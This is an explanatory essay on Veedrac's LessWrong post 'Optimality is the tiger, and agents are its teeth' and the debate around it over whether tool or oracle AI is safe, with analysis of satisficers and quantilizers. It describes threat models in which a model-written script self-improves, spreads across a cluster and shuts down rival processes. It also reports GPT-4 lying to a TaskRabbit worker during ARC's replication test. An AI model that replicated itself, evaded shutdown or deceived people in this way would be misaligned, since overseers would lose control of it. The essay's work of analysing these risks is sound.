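# "Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth": the argument that strong optimization is dangerous without an agent

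## The post and the dispute it entered

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* is an essay on the risks of advanced AI. The pseudonymous writer Veedrac published it on 2 April 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk. Veedrac argues that a very capable AI is dangerous because its answers are so good, whether or not it has goals. Some of the best possible answers to an ordinary question will be plans, programs or inventions that can do enormous harm once somebody uses them. In Veedrac's argument, agents, meaning systems that pursue goals, are the most convenient means by which a good answer does harm.

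The post opens as a story in the second person. "You" have built a text-predicting model and gone through the usual worries about AI, satisfying yourself that none of them applies: the model has no wants, no long-range plans and no conception of itself. The story then breaks off for an interlude, in which Veedrac asks readers to state which of these safeguards they expect to fail. The interlude also holds a complaint about both camps. People who fear limited models rarely describe a specific failure, and people who think such models too weak to be dangerous rarely say how strong a model would have to be. When the story resumes, you ask for a better way to get paperclips, the model answers with a short program that amounts to an agent, and you sensibly decline to run it. Veedrac goes on to imagine what might have happened if you had, then drops the story and argues in the first person. (Paperclips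 are the customary example in writing on AI risk because a goal that dull makes it plain that the catastrophe owes nothing to malice.)

### The terms

An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal and adjusts them to what happens. A dog chasing a ball is an agent, and so is a program that is told to book a cheap flight and tries a second airline when the first has sold out. Current definitions of an AI agent are demanding. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines one as an AI that can make plans, complete tasks with many steps and uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. Veedrac's definition is much less demanding, requiring only a stated goal and a small routine for pursuing it, so a few lines of code can qualify.

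A tool AI works out information or plans, displays them and leaves every action to a person, as a navigation app shows the fastest route and leaves the driving to you. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions, such as which of ten compounds is most likely to kill a bacterium. People have proposed both as ways to use a powerful AI without letting it act, and much of the post challenges the belief that this makes the AI safe.

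A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text. Given "The capital of France is", it assigns a high probability to "Paris". People also use the phrase for an application built around a language model, which takes in information from its environment and acts on it, a usage that *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) calls confusing. Engineers use the word "scaffold" for the ordinary code that turns the model into such an application. This code feeds the model prompts, runs the outputs and returns the results. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the term also covers the tools that the code gives the model, such as a memory or a web browser. A language model can therefore be part of an agent without being an agent itself. In Veedrac's story, the model starts with little more than a prompt window and writes the scaffold.

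The remaining terms, optimizer and optimality, are easy to confuse. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a set of possibilities for those that score high on some objective represented inside the system. A chess engine comparing moves is an optimizer. So is the training procedure that adjusts a neural network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts affect one another. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, however well it keeps the water in, because its designer did the searching.

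Veedrac uses "optimality" to mean how close something comes to the best possible answer, and the bottle cap is highly optimal in this sense. When a commenter took Yudkowsky to hold that optimality and agency are the same thing, Veedrac replied with two more examples like the bottle cap. The first is a best-fit line on a chart. The usual method picks the line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical gaps between it and the data points, so no other straight line does better by that measure, but the line itself does no optimizing. The second is a nuclear weapon, which comes very close to the best possible answer within its domain and is not an agent. Elsewhere in the comments, Veedrac used a dog for the opposite case, since it has goals and pursues them, but nobody thinks it dangerous for that reason. These examples show that optimality and agency can exist separately. Most of the dispute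 is about whether they can do so in an AI good enough to be worth worrying about.

Hubinger and colleagues worried that training might produce a network that is itself an optimizer, with an objective its developers never chose. Veedrac designed the story largely to rule out this possibility. The model in it takes only short steps of inference and has no sustained optimizing loop inside, so any harm that follows must have another explanation.

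### The debate over systems that only plan

Veedrac wrote the post after reading a parenthetical remark by the blogger Scott Alexander. In 2022 Alexander reviewed a long debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to end in catastrophe, and Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI. They had debated by text chat in September 2021, and the transcript came out that November. Alexander's remark was that both men were using "consequentialist" to mean "agent-like", not to refer to the moral theory that judges acts by their results. Veedrac presented the post as an attempt at explanation inspired by the remark, more than as a criticism of it.

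Both debaters accepted, at least for the sake of argument, that an AI able to destroy the world might arrive soon. Yudkowsky held that whoever built such a system first would have to use it to do something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building a worse one. His stand-in example was a swarm of tiny machines that melts all the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI runs. A planning system therefore has to be strong enough to devise something on that scale, because showing that a weak one is safe would not help. Its safety has to come from only proposing the plan and leaving people to carry it out.

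Ngo thought such systems might exist, at least at levels somewhat above human ability. He imagined a planner that takes in a situation and a goal and returns a plan for getting from one to the other, even if the situation does not exist. He suggested that this planner cares about outcomes in a sense, because its plans would bring them about if somebody followed them, but that this is different from trying to achieve something in the situation it is actually in. Alexander illustrated the idea by saying that the planner would treat defeating Voldemort and ending world hunger as the same sort of problem. Ngo also pointed to GPT-3, a leading language model of the time, which could reason fairly well without being very agentic. He suspected that humans seek power mainly because evolution rewarded it, and that training an AI on mathematics or science would reward it much less.

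Yudkowsky granted that such a planner would be noticeably less dangerous, but he denied that the difference went deep. Given a description of the actual world, the same planner would produce plans as dangerous as any agent's, with no change to its internal workings. He didn't think putting a person in between helped much either. If an AI designs nanomachines, it makes no obvious difference whether the AI sends the DNA sequences to a laboratory itself or a person retypes them into an email. Yudkowsky thought the danger lay in how hard the plan was to find. A one-line program that prints an instruction to go and save the world is perfectly safe because it hasn't searched for a way to do so. Finding a plan that would really save the world takes a search powerful enough to find lethal plans as well. Nate Soares, who was moderating, said some listeners would still see a difference between describing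 a plan and executing it. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a difference, but replied that the planner was only a single line of shell code, a typed command to the computer, away from the thing everybody feared.

Alexander had once found the argument for tool AI convincing, but Yudkowsky's replies changed his mind. (He used "tool AI" loosely, for any system that does one specific thing well, including self-driving software. Ngo's planner fits the narrower sense given above.) Alexander became convinced that an oracle could accidentally turn into an agent during training, though he could not tell whether the chance was 50% or 99%. A text predictor good enough to predict what a malevolent agent would do must contain an accurate model of such an agent, and a training process that blindly selects for higher reward might happen to connect that model to the output.

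Veedrac's story reaches the line of shell code more directly, without an accident in training or a malicious agent hidden in the network. The user asks for a better way to get paperclips, and a shell script is a good answer. The story also describes a case that Alexander's gloss of "consequentialist" as "agent-like" leaves out. Veedrac maintains that the model is not agent-like, at least before anybody runs the script, yet its answer reflects an estimate of what the script would do. The model reasons about consequences without having a stake in them. Alexander's gloss leaves no word for this, which makes it easy to assume that a system without goals will not produce the kind of output that worried Yudkowsky.

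### Yudkowsky's wishes and Veedrac's answers

Veedrac acknowledged a debt to an older thought experiment, the Outcome Pump from Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). The device has no mind. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. The user can also give each outcome its own chance of a reset. An outcome's probability is then proportional to its ordinary probability multiplied by the chance of no reset. For example, if the user sets a 99% chance of a reset when a fair coin lands heads and 1% when it lands tails, heads gets 0.5 × 0.01 and tails gets 0.5 × 0.99, so the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

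In Yudkowsky's example, your mother is trapped in a burning building and you, in a wheelchair, cannot go in after her. You set the pump so that a reset becomes less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, which makes a reset very unlikely. If you forbid explosions, she falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck. You can keep adding conditions, but you also care about her health, her state of mind and many other things you never thought to mention, and anything you leave out has no effect on whether the pump resets. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

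Veedrac takes this to show that searching possible futures for the one that best fits a description will tend to produce something nobody wanted. The pump searches the real world at the moment of the wish. In Veedrac's story, some of the searching happens earlier, during training, when backpropagation (which calculates how each weight contributed to the network's errors so that training can correct them) shapes the model and no one is at risk. The rest happens later, if somebody runs the program. In between, the model only gives an answer, which is dangerous because training has made the model so good at answering.

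Veedrac argues that building machines that don't search over possible futures would not remove the danger, because a user can still get a dangerous answer from a model that did no such search.

I would not make the gap between the two writers too wide, though.

In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky wrote that the point of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* is the complexity of human values, and that its example is not about an AI. In the debate with Ngo, he also recalled urging people to picture a paperclip-maximizing AI as a malfunctioning time machine with no mind in it. He said it was a fact about the universe, not about the maximizer, that building lethal machines would lead to more paperclips. This comes close to Veedrac's view that the dangerous answers are there among the good ones. They still differ over how those answers are reached. Yudkowsky held that it takes a strong search,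 and Veedrac that it takes only a model that training has made good enough.

### Reception

Each year, LessWrong's users vote on which older posts have held up. In *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* (2024), Veedrac's post ranks 23rd of the 161 that finished with a positive score (the list counts from 0, so it shows the post as 22). Of the 5,330 posts published on the site in 2022, 168 reached the final vote, in which 333 people took part. The ranking reflects how much a community already worried about AI valued the post, and doesn't test its argument. One reviewer recommended the post for people who do not understand, or do not accept, the classic scenarios in which an AI takes over. Another reader thought its point extremely important but found it very hard to read, and counted about 120 uses of the word "it", often with no clear referent. A third complained that the post read more like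 a story than an argument.

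## How a model without goals comes to write an agent

In *All of Veedrac's Comments + Replies*, Veedrac says the story is about what goes wrong when people have a capable system that does not share their values and try to make it safe by blocking the particular ways its abilities could do frightening things. The builder in the story relies on six such limits.

### What the builder relies on

- The model has no wants. Its training rewarded good answers, and a side-goal such as gathering resources would never have helped it to give them. The builder takes this to rule out a model that seeks power for itself.
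- It cannot plan beyond one forward pass, the single run of calculations through the network that yields the next scrap of text. The model has no memory, and the builder reckons that one pass is worth about ten seconds of human thought. That is too short for a long scheme, let alone one that the model also hides from its evaluators.
- Its ideas are not superhuman. They are often better than what a person would improvise, but nothing that the model works out in one call carries over to the next, so knowledge never builds up. People should always be able to check a proposal before they try it.
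- It has no sense of itself as a real system. Its training texts mixed fact with fiction and never referred to this particular model, so it has no reason to prefer acting on the real world to acting in an imaginary one.
- Its knowledge is patchy. It does not know what day it is, whom it is working for or the layout of any particular factory. If it did come up with a disastrous ten-second plan, some detail would be wrong and the plan would fail.
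- It is not a robust general reasoner. The network is a pile of special-purpose tricks and memorized material with some fragments of general reasoning among them, and nobody can get unlimited intelligence by running those fragments over and over.

One commenter objected that if a system is safe only because of its deficiencies, a larger version would foreseeably be unsafe, and that this is reason enough not to trust the smaller one. Veedrac replied that most of the six safeguards are differences in kind that training builds into the network, so more scale would not simply remove them. Veedrac had never claimed that the model was safe in reality, and offered it only as a test dummy. In Veedrac's account, all six safeguards still hold for the model, but nearly all of them fail for the system that grows up around it.

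### A better way to get paperclips

The builder starts the model from a terminal. A prefilled line introduces a conversation with a smart, helpful, concise and truthful language model. Asked for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, the model suggests buying them from one of two online shops. The builder asks for a better way, and the model answers with a short shell script, a list of commands for the computer to carry out. In pseudocode it does this:

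```
goal = "This program should get as many paperclips as it can by tomorrow.
        To consult the model again, call it like this: ..."
```

ideas = ask_model(goal + "List some ideas, one per line.")

for each idea in ideas:
    code = ask_model(goal + "Write code to carry out this idea: " + idea)
    run(code)
```

The text stored as the goal goes into every call. It supplies an aim and an instruction for calling the model, both of which the model lacks. With that instruction, any piece of generated code can make further calls.

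Veedrac argues that the model needs no hidden motive to write this. It only has to contain the knowledge that current models can turn simple ideas into working programs, and some estimate of whether that would be an effective way to get paperclips. The model is imitating a helpful assistant, and a helpful assistant would know about such a tool. Veedrac thinks a text predictor can give an answer this good because training on a vast range of text left it with "a small sliver of general optimality".

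A commenter, dkirmani, called general optimality a fake concept because no compression program can shrink every book in the Library of Babel, Borges's imaginary library of all possible books. A program that compresses some texts better must compress others worse. Veedrac answered that a system can still become both more general and better in useful ways. Dkirmani allowed that the phrase makes sense for the sort of text found on the internet, but not for a search through all possible designs. Veedrac agreed, but thought this mattered only in a world where no observation tells you anything about any other. For the script itself, dkirmani's concession seems enough to me, because the internet is full of shell scripts and advice on buying things. The later parts of the story take the model much further from anything in its training, so the objection is stronger there.

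The script would not have worked as written. It calls the model through a program named "query-model", but the builder runs the model with a different command. Veedrac calls the name a realistic fabrication, since the model has no way of knowing how anybody runs it. If no such program exists, the shell reports an error, the list of ideas comes back empty and the loop finishes without running anything. The rest of the story works only if the guess was right or somebody corrected it.

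The script in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* has a second fault, which the post does not mention. It stores each idea under the name SUGGESTION but asks for code using SUGESTION, with one G missing. A shell normally treats an unknown name as empty text, so the script would ask for code to implement a blank suggestion, once for every idea on the list. The goal would still appear before the blank, so the model might well return some code for getting paperclips, but the ideas would be lost.

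Even with both faults corrected, the script is an agent only by Veedrac's broad definition. It never passes the results of the code it runs back to the model, so it cannot try something else when an idea fails.

### If the builder had run it

The builder goes back to the original advice and never runs the script, but Veedrac imagines three ways the run might have gone.

It might have crashed. Generated code is full of small unchecked assumptions, and an error in one subprogram can bring down the programs that depend on it. Or it might have had a clumsy sort of success, perhaps by sending thousands of emails or placing a dozen orders with Amazon, some of which would fail for want of a login. (Veedrac pictures these attempts running in parallel. The script as written would run them one after another, unless the generated code put itself in the background.)

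The third possibility is the one that kills everybody, and it has several links.

The prompt describes a program with a goal. The process begins when one call to the model suggests improving how the program coordinates its calls, such as by measuring the time left and passing that figure to later ones. This assumes that the model can work out from a prompt what kind of system it belongs to and what that system lacks. The prompt bypasses the safeguard about self-knowledge by supplying some of the facts that training left out.

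One reader gave up on the story at this point, asking why a model with no conception of itself, and so no idea where its prompts came from, would start thinking about its role in an agent. Veedrac replied that training does not reward self-knowledge, but a prompt can still imply true facts about the model. A prompt might describe a tree of calls to a language model, list the scripts for making more calls, estimate their cost and ask which tasks would best advance the goal. To continue it sensibly, the model has to work out something about how such a system would decide, but it need not believe that the system exists. Another commenter cited a demonstration in which ChatGPT imitated a computer with an imaginary internet connection. When the user visited the chatbot's address on that computer, ChatGPT gave the replies of a language-model assistant.

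This is a good answer for the prompt that Veedrac describes. But the first script's prompt contains only the goal and a line on how to call the model. Some earlier call would have to write the richer prompt, so the reply better explains how the process could continue than how it would start.

The code for measuring time cannot alter its parent loop, which is already running, so the model next writes a new version of the whole loop with the improvement built in. (Veedrac compares the result to a quine, a program that prints its own source code.) Calls from the new loop propose further changes, and the branching continues. The original prompt does not include the script's source, so the model has to reconstruct it or write code that finds it on disk. Rewriting the loop takes competent programming with nobody there to debug it, but it gets around the limit on planning because each call's results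 now survive in the programs and prompts it leaves behind.

The builder had dismissed the worry that the model might plan across calls, because developers had trained it mainly to predict existing text. They had given it only a little training on continuing its own output, with most of its parameters fixed. A commenter thought this safeguard had failed before the story began, since a language model can pass information to its later steps by writing it down, and it does better when it reasons step by step than when it answers all at once. Veedrac answered that a model able to plan this way wouldn't necessarily do so. Training would heavily penalize it for repeating old text just to keep it in view, since real documents rarely do that. Veedrac then conceded that this argument wasn't strong enough and might stop holding at an inconvenient moment. The story doesn't depend on who was right, because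 its script passes the output of one call to the next.

The programs then run commands that inspect the computer and add the results to later prompts, which makes up for the model's patchy knowledge. They also spread to other machines on the local cluster, using access commands still stored in the shell's history. Veedrac assumes that the model writes code that can survive the failure of its parts, reasoning that even ten seconds of thought is enough to foresee that programs fail. He also assumes that the builder left working access to the cluster where the programs could find it.

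By this stage there are many programs, and much of their work is wasted because many are near-copies of one another. One branch starts recording its children's results in a shared database on disk, and further calls summarize and criticize those results. The third safeguard, that knowledge never builds up between calls, no longer applies to the system as a whole. This step works only if the model can tell good results from bad ones. Otherwise, the database will fill up with mistakes.

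Finally, the organized branch shuts down the others, keeping a record of their programs so that it can check later that it is preserving their intent. A commenter asked how it could do this if each program can see only the outputs of its own children. Veedrac replied that the tree only describes which program started which. The programs are all ordinary jobs on the same computer with the same permissions, so any of them can list the running processes and stop one. The commenter accepted this, and computers do normally work this way. Tighter permissions for each program would prevent the shutdown, but Veedrac's point was that such limits would not be there by default.

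### How much the loop has to supply

The model never changes during this process. Veedrac writes that the system evolves around the model, and compares it with human societies. Evolution gave mammals a concern for their young and much later produced humans, whose societies pursue aims that evolution never selected for. Similarly, nobody trained the model to build a network of self-improving programs, but a loop used the model's skill with ordinary text to build one.

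All of the growth must therefore come from arranging calls to the same model more cleverly. The sixth safeguard matters here because it is the claim that looping the model's fragments of reasoning will not produce a general reasoner. Veedrac's main answer is that there can be many branches, and most can fail so long as one survives. Suppose, for illustration, that each branch has five links and each link has an even chance of working. A single branch then succeeds about 3% of the time, while at least one of a hundred independent branches succeeds about 96% of the time. But the branches aren't independent, because they all rely on the same model. If the model always guesses the wrong name for the program that runs it, all hundred branches fail.

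### Loops that people have built since

A 2023 test resembled the story's setting. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, put early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 into a simple loop that let the model run code, reason in writing and delegate to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether this program could earn more money, set up further copies and make itself more robust when running on a cloud server with a little money and an account for calling a language model. The tasks included setting up another language model on a new server and hiding the program's traces on the current one.

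GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating itself, acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown. ARC had not given it any extra training for these tasks and did not test the final version. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the model was prone to making things up, and its complex plans often failed as it carried them out. The test became famous for an episode in which GPT-4 got a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, to solve a CAPTCHA, and claimed to have a vision impairment when the worker asked if it was a robot. GPT-4 had more help than the anecdote suggests. The researchers supplied the TaskRabbit account and suggested hiring somebody. One of them clicked the links and typed the text because GPT-4 could not browse the web, and nudged the model's reasoning when it stalled.

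Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, called these abilities "autonomous replication and adaptation", which covers acquiring resources, making copies and coping with new challenges in the real world. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported that GPT-4o scored 0% on such tasks over 100 trials, although it completed some of the steps. It often spent a long time debugging simple mistakes by trial and error, such as misusing the interface to another program. This is much like Veedrac's first outcome, the crash. Both models are old now, so their failures are poor evidence about what a model of 2026 would do in the same loop.

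The loop is now ordinary engineering. Brooker (2026), who works on such systems at Amazon Web Services, defines an AI agent in *Agent Safety is a Box* as something that runs models and tools in a loop. Researchers now also study calling the model from inside the loop. In an early version, described in *Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), the model works in a REPL, a programming session that runs one statement at a time and shows the result before the next. Any session can open another for a subtask, pass it some inputs and receive a value back. In the experiments, opening further sessions was crucial for solving the tasks.

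*Recursive Language Models* (2025) uses a similar arrangement for long or complicated material. The model writes code to examine the material, receives a shortened version of the output and then writes more code. The code can call a language model once for a simple subtask, or start a complete new loop, with its own programming session and calls, for a harder one. As in Veedrac's script, the prompt contains the instructions for doing this. This supports part of Veedrac's reply about self-knowledge, since the instructions that a model can call a model, and when it should, take only a few lines of text.

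Unlike the script, these systems send results back. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes the process formally. An ordinary language model is a function *f* that takes the whole text so far, *x*, and returns the next piece, *f*(*x*). A recursive model keeps a stack of separate texts, called frames, and reads only the top one. This active frame is written Π(*x*), so the next piece is *f*(Π(*x*)). Say the task is to add up the stock of three paperclip shops. The model opens a new frame for the first shop, counts the stock there and returns 400. The parent frame receives only the 400, not the working. This lets a model with a limited span of attention handle a job too large for any one frame, which considerably weakens the builder's second safeguard.

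Veedrac was right that a simple loop can turn a text predictor into something that acts, checks the result and acts again. But these systems are no evidence for the harder claim, that a model would produce the loop unasked, because people wrote the loops and told the models how to use them. The training also differs, since *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* treats recursive calling as something for a model to learn, while the model in the story had no training that rewarded it.

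A model that calls itself does not necessarily grow, because each recursive call returns its answer to the call that made it and then ends. The swarm in the story needs programs that keep running after returning an answer, copy themselves to other machines and replace the loop that started them.

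## Whether highly optimized answers are dangerous in themselves

The paperclip story is a single case, and Veedrac offered it in support of a much more general claim. In the comments on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a reader tried to restate that claim in plain words, and Veedrac called the attempt "mostly a really good summary". As an argument, it runs like this:

1. An answer very close to the best possible one will draw on powerful means, because weaker means would give a weaker result.
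2. Powerful means are dangerous unless somebody aims them well.
3. Agents are the most accessible powerful means, because an agent can meet a wide range of circumstances and still hit its target.
4. So an excellent answer to an open-ended request tends to involve an agent, and tends to be dangerous.

Veedrac's later replies show that the claim needs the word "open-ended", which the reader's summary left out. The reader also thought that agents only happen to be the easiest means in our universe. If something like nanotechnology could do the same work more easily, strong optimization would find that instead, and the danger would be much the same.

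Veedrac's one correction was that agency is "primarily a way to actualize power, rather than a source of it". A dog, for example, has plenty of agency but very little power. A few lines of clumsy code make the paperclip script an agent, but nearly all its power comes from the model those lines call.

The post's main evidence from outside the story is human history. People discovered the structure of DNA and developed physics and computing for reasons other than ending the human race, but what they learned put engineered viruses and nuclear weapons within reach. This is good evidence that general ability brings dangerous things closer, but weaker evidence that agents are incidental, because people built the atomic bomb deliberately.

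In a tweet on 26 May 2024, Rohit Krishnan suggested that language models might set bad objectives by mistake because they are not built like people inside. Veedrac replied that this missed the argument, which is that selecting for one thing trades off other things, whether or not anybody intends it, and that harder selection trades off more. A superintelligent AI would by definition be very good at selecting outcomes, so Veedrac argued that its effects would come at the expense of much that people want, including being alive. Veedrac added that nobody knows how to give an AI preferences that hold up under even trivial selection pressure. When Thomas Kwa asked what that phrase meant, Veedrac gave the example of a moderately smart person trying a few prompts to get the model to do something else.

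Trade-offs of this kind are familiar, as when breeders select chickens for fast growth and get birds with weak legs. But when things are badly arranged to begin with, a single change can improve several of them at once, and trade-offs become unavoidable only when no such changes are left. A moderately better answer may therefore make nothing else worse. The restatement also relies on agency more than the 2022 post did, since Veedrac describes the AI in it as "trying to do a thing", while the model in the story was not trying to do anything.

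### A piece of wood and a baseball

One commenter objected that most outputs of extreme optimization are harmless. For example, the capabilities needed to measure a piece of wood to the nearest atom might be dangerous, but the output is a number on a sheet of paper. The commenter concluded that the danger lies in the optimization process, not its output, which is nearly the reverse of Veedrac's view.

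Veedrac agreed that the number is harmless, but said this was because a length has little room to be anything else. Newton–Raphson, a standard method for solving equations, is safe for the same reason. To solve *f*(*x*) = 0, it repeatedly replaces a guess *x* with *x* − *f*(*x*)/*f*′(*x*), where *f*′ is the slope of *f*. For *x*² − 2 = 0, a first guess of 1 becomes 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.41422. Running it longer only produces a number closer to the square root of 2.

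If you ask instead for the shortest program that would get the wood measured, the answer can involve anything a program can do. Veedrac counts this as dangerous but doesn't explain why. Presumably the reason is that instructions about what to leave alone would make the program longer, so the shortest one omits them.

Veedrac also claimed that a baseball sufficiently optimized for speed would end the world, as would a widget sufficiently optimized for ease of manufacture or a sufficiently optimized book, but that a dumpling optimized to weigh exactly one kilogram would not. The baseball claim is the easiest to check. A 145-gram ball moving at nine-tenths of the speed of light has about as much energy as four megatons of TNT, and its energy grows without limit as its speed approaches that of light.

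The fastest possible baseball, one of Veedrac's examples, is dangerous because it is moving. A page describing it would hurt nobody until somebody built the launcher. Veedrac's examples mix extreme answers with extreme states of the world, and the baseball supports only the claim that extreme states of the world are dangerous. The book, another example, is closer to what a language model produces because it can do harm only through its readers, but Veedrac doesn't say what the book would be optimized for.

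Another commenter disputed the word "most", arguing that most features people know how to ask for would be dangerous in an extreme form. Neither commenter said how to count features or outputs, so the dispute has no clear answer.

### Life within narrow bands

One possible reason extreme outcomes are dangerous, given in another comment, is that human life depends on a huge number of conditions staying within fairly narrow ranges. These include the force of gravity, the oxygen in the air, the sunlight reaching the ground and the virulence of viruses. The world is only mildly optimized, so these conditions mostly stay where people need them. Optimizing hard for anything else pushes some of them to extremes.

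The commenter thought this was true even of a moderate target, such as keeping oxygen at exactly 21.45600% of the air, because hitting a value so precisely takes extreme measures elsewhere. In the commenter's view, perfect optimization would by default produce something like a random draw from all the possible ways the Earth could be, and a world that still looks normal has not been optimized very hard. Veedrac agreed and added that extremes tend to spread. For example, a baseball at extreme speed also produces extreme radiation nearby.

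If the result is a random draw, the conclusion follows easily. Suppose people need 100 independent conditions, and each has an even chance of falling within its safe range. The chance that all 100 do is (1/2)¹⁰⁰, or less than one in 10²⁹.

Optimization normally starts from the world as it is and changes only what the chosen means affect, rather than picking at random from all the possible worlds that meet the target. A thermostat that holds a room at exactly 20 degrees does not change the number of rabbits outside. The best atomic clocks would lose less than a second in a billion years. Most of the possible worlds containing such a clock may well be uninhabitable, but physicists got that precision by shielding a small piece of apparatus from everything else, and the world around the clocks looks normal.

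A weaker version of the argument still holds. Nobody can shield the whole atmosphere, so an optimizer that had to keep its oxygen level fixed to five decimal places would need to control whatever changes that level, including forests, fires, factories and eventually people. A more precise target would require controlling more of the world, because smaller disturbances would matter. This is a reason to expect harm when much of the world affects the target, but not to expect it from extreme optimization as such.

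One reader concluded that if an AI has access to extreme optimization power, the description of any safe objective must have some minimum length, measured by Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing). Veedrac thought this was literally true, though he would have put it differently. The claim fits Yudkowsky's example of the burning building, where every condition left out of the wish was a way for it to go wrong. The required length depends on how many conditions the optimizer is likely to disturb.

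### The best of a million plans

A small calculation shows how a search could arrive at agents without wanting them. The numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose that one plan in a million builds an agent, that every such plan is dangerous, and that these plans outrank all the others. A system draws *N* plans at random and returns the best one. It avoids an agent only if none of the *N* plans builds one, so the chance that it returns a dangerous plan is

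1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^*N*

The chance is about 1% with 10,000 plans, 63% with a million, and 99.995% with ten million. Only the number of plans compared differs between these cases, and in each one the system has no goal beyond returning the highest-scoring plan.

The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that dangerous plans outrank all others. Their rarity matters much less, since a search a thousand times larger makes up for plans a thousand times rarer. The table's columns differ only in how plans are ranked. In the middle column, each agent-building plan ties with 99 harmless ones, and the system breaks ties at random. In the last column, a plan's score is unrelated to whether it is dangerous.

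| Plans compared | Agent-building plans outrank all others | 99 harmless plans tie with each of them | Score unrelated to danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.6% | 0.0001% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 1% | 0.0001% |

Whether dangerous plans rank highest depends on the request. If you want as many paperclips as possible, an agent that keeps finding new sources will beat a shopping list, but for 500 by tomorrow, the shopping list is probably just as good and much less trouble. Veedrac's premises are most plausible when no amount would be enough for the user.

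### Settling for good enough

A satisficer, a system that accepts any option above a set bar instead of seeking the best one, reduces the danger only if ordinary plans can clear the bar. Suppose one plan in a million is dangerous, and all the dangerous plans are in the top 1%. If the bar admits that top 1% and the system picks among them at random, the chance of a dangerous plan is 10⁻⁶ divided by 0.01, or 0.01%. But if the bar is so high that only agent-building plans clear it, every acceptable plan is dangerous.

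Stuart Armstrong had raised a further problem in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). He imagined a satisficer whose target is an expected nine paperclips, which it could reach by being 90% sure of having made ten. If the satisficer can modify itself, one way to meet its target is to become a maximizer, a system that always takes the option with the highest expected score. A maximizer can expect to do at least as well as a satisficer with the same measure of success, except where others punish it for being a maximizer. The satisficer's rule therefore doesn't exclude the change, which may be easier than carrying out a complicated plan.

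Armstrong's argument shows that a satisficer *may* become a maximizer, which is a weaker claim than his title suggests. If a satisficer picked at random from the acceptable plans, its chance of producing a maximizer would equal the share of those plans that produce one. Armstrong's argument therefore depends on such plans being favoured because they are easier. This is a real concern for a language model, because a short script that calls the model again is easier to write than a detailed plan for a factory.

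Jessica Taylor (2016), in *Quantilizers*, proposed fixing the fraction of options instead of the score they must reach. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution that people have reason to trust, such as the plans a competent person might write. It ranks the options by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, in proportion to how likely each was to begin with. If the base distribution gives option *a* a probability of γ(*a*), the quantilizer chooses it with a probability of at most γ(*a*)/*q*. For any cost that is never negative, adding up over all the options gives

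expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost under the base distribution

Quantilizing is attractive because nobody has to know in advance what the cost is. Picking from the top 1% can make any harm the designers forgot about at most 100 times worse on average than picking from the base distribution. In the example, the risk rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, which is the largest increase the bound allows. If *q* were one in a million, the bound would allow that risk to become a certainty.

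A limited search for the best plan has a similar guarantee. Picking the best of *N* random plans makes any particular plan at most *N* times more likely to be chosen, so the chance of choosing a dangerous one stays near 1% for 10,000 plans.

The protection these bounds give depends on the base distribution. If that distribution were the random draw over possible Earths from the argument about narrow bands, almost every option would already be fatal and the guarantee would be worthless. The risk also grows with use. If each request has a 0.01% chance of producing a dangerous plan, 10,000 independent requests have about a 63% chance of producing at least one. And if only agent-building plans would do the job, a quantilizer set at 1% will almost always fail.

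That last point supports Veedrac's argument. A quantilizer reduces the danger by giving up some answer quality, and the calculation is the same whether or not an agent does the picking.

### Whether agency and power come apart

The sharpest critic in the comments thought that Veedrac had started with a high-level intuition, built elaborate explanations around it and then presented the result as an argument. The critic blamed the people upvoting the post more than the post itself. The criticism is partly fair, because the argument depends mostly on the ranking of plans, which the post supports with a story and a few examples, but it doesn't show that the ranking is wrong.

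Another reader's summary, which Veedrac had called a reasonable takeaway, described agency as "orthogonal" to optimization power, meaning that a system can have any amount of one with any amount of the other. The critic also objected that this was false on any reasonable definition of the two. Veedrac replied that acting on something obviously helps you optimize it, but that working out the steps of a plan is a different skill from carrying them out or wanting somebody to. On this view, agency is mostly about carrying out plans and wanting them carried out.

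The critic's main objection was that a system generally has to keep thinking while it acts, so it is misleading to picture a complete plan with agency added only at the end. The critic allowed that Yudkowsky's single line of code might be all that separates an oracle from an agent in the limit of unlimited ability, but thought that reasoning from that limit leads to wrong conclusions about realistic systems.

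Veedrac answered that the story contains no complete plan. The model supplies one action at a time, on request, and its optimization power is its ability to suggest a good next action given what has happened so far. The critic admitted to not having read the post carefully but kept the objection. Veedrac's answer works for the later part of the story, where programs feed results back into new prompts, but not for the original script, which never gives the model the results of its ideas. And if a model can choose good next actions in response to events, much of what makes an agent effective is already in the model, and the loop adds little beyond letting it act.

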